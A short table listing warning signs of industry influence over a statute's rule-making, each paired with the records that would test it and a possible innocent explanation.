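| Warning sign | Record needed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Industry wins far more weakenings than critics win strengthenings | Every request, sorted by effect, beside the final text | The critics asked for things the statute does not allow |
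| A duty shrinks after meetings that only developers attended | A dated contact log and every draft | The developers showed that nobody could carry out the duty |
| Small groups drop out between rounds | The names of participants in each round | They had already got what they wanted |
| A subject in the statute never reaches the agenda | The opening questions and a list of refused topics | Another law already deals with it |
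| A draft repeats a company's wording | The company's papers, with dates | Both copied the same technical standard |
| The final text differs from the last public draft, with no reason given | Both texts and the officials' notes | Lawyers corrected a mistake |
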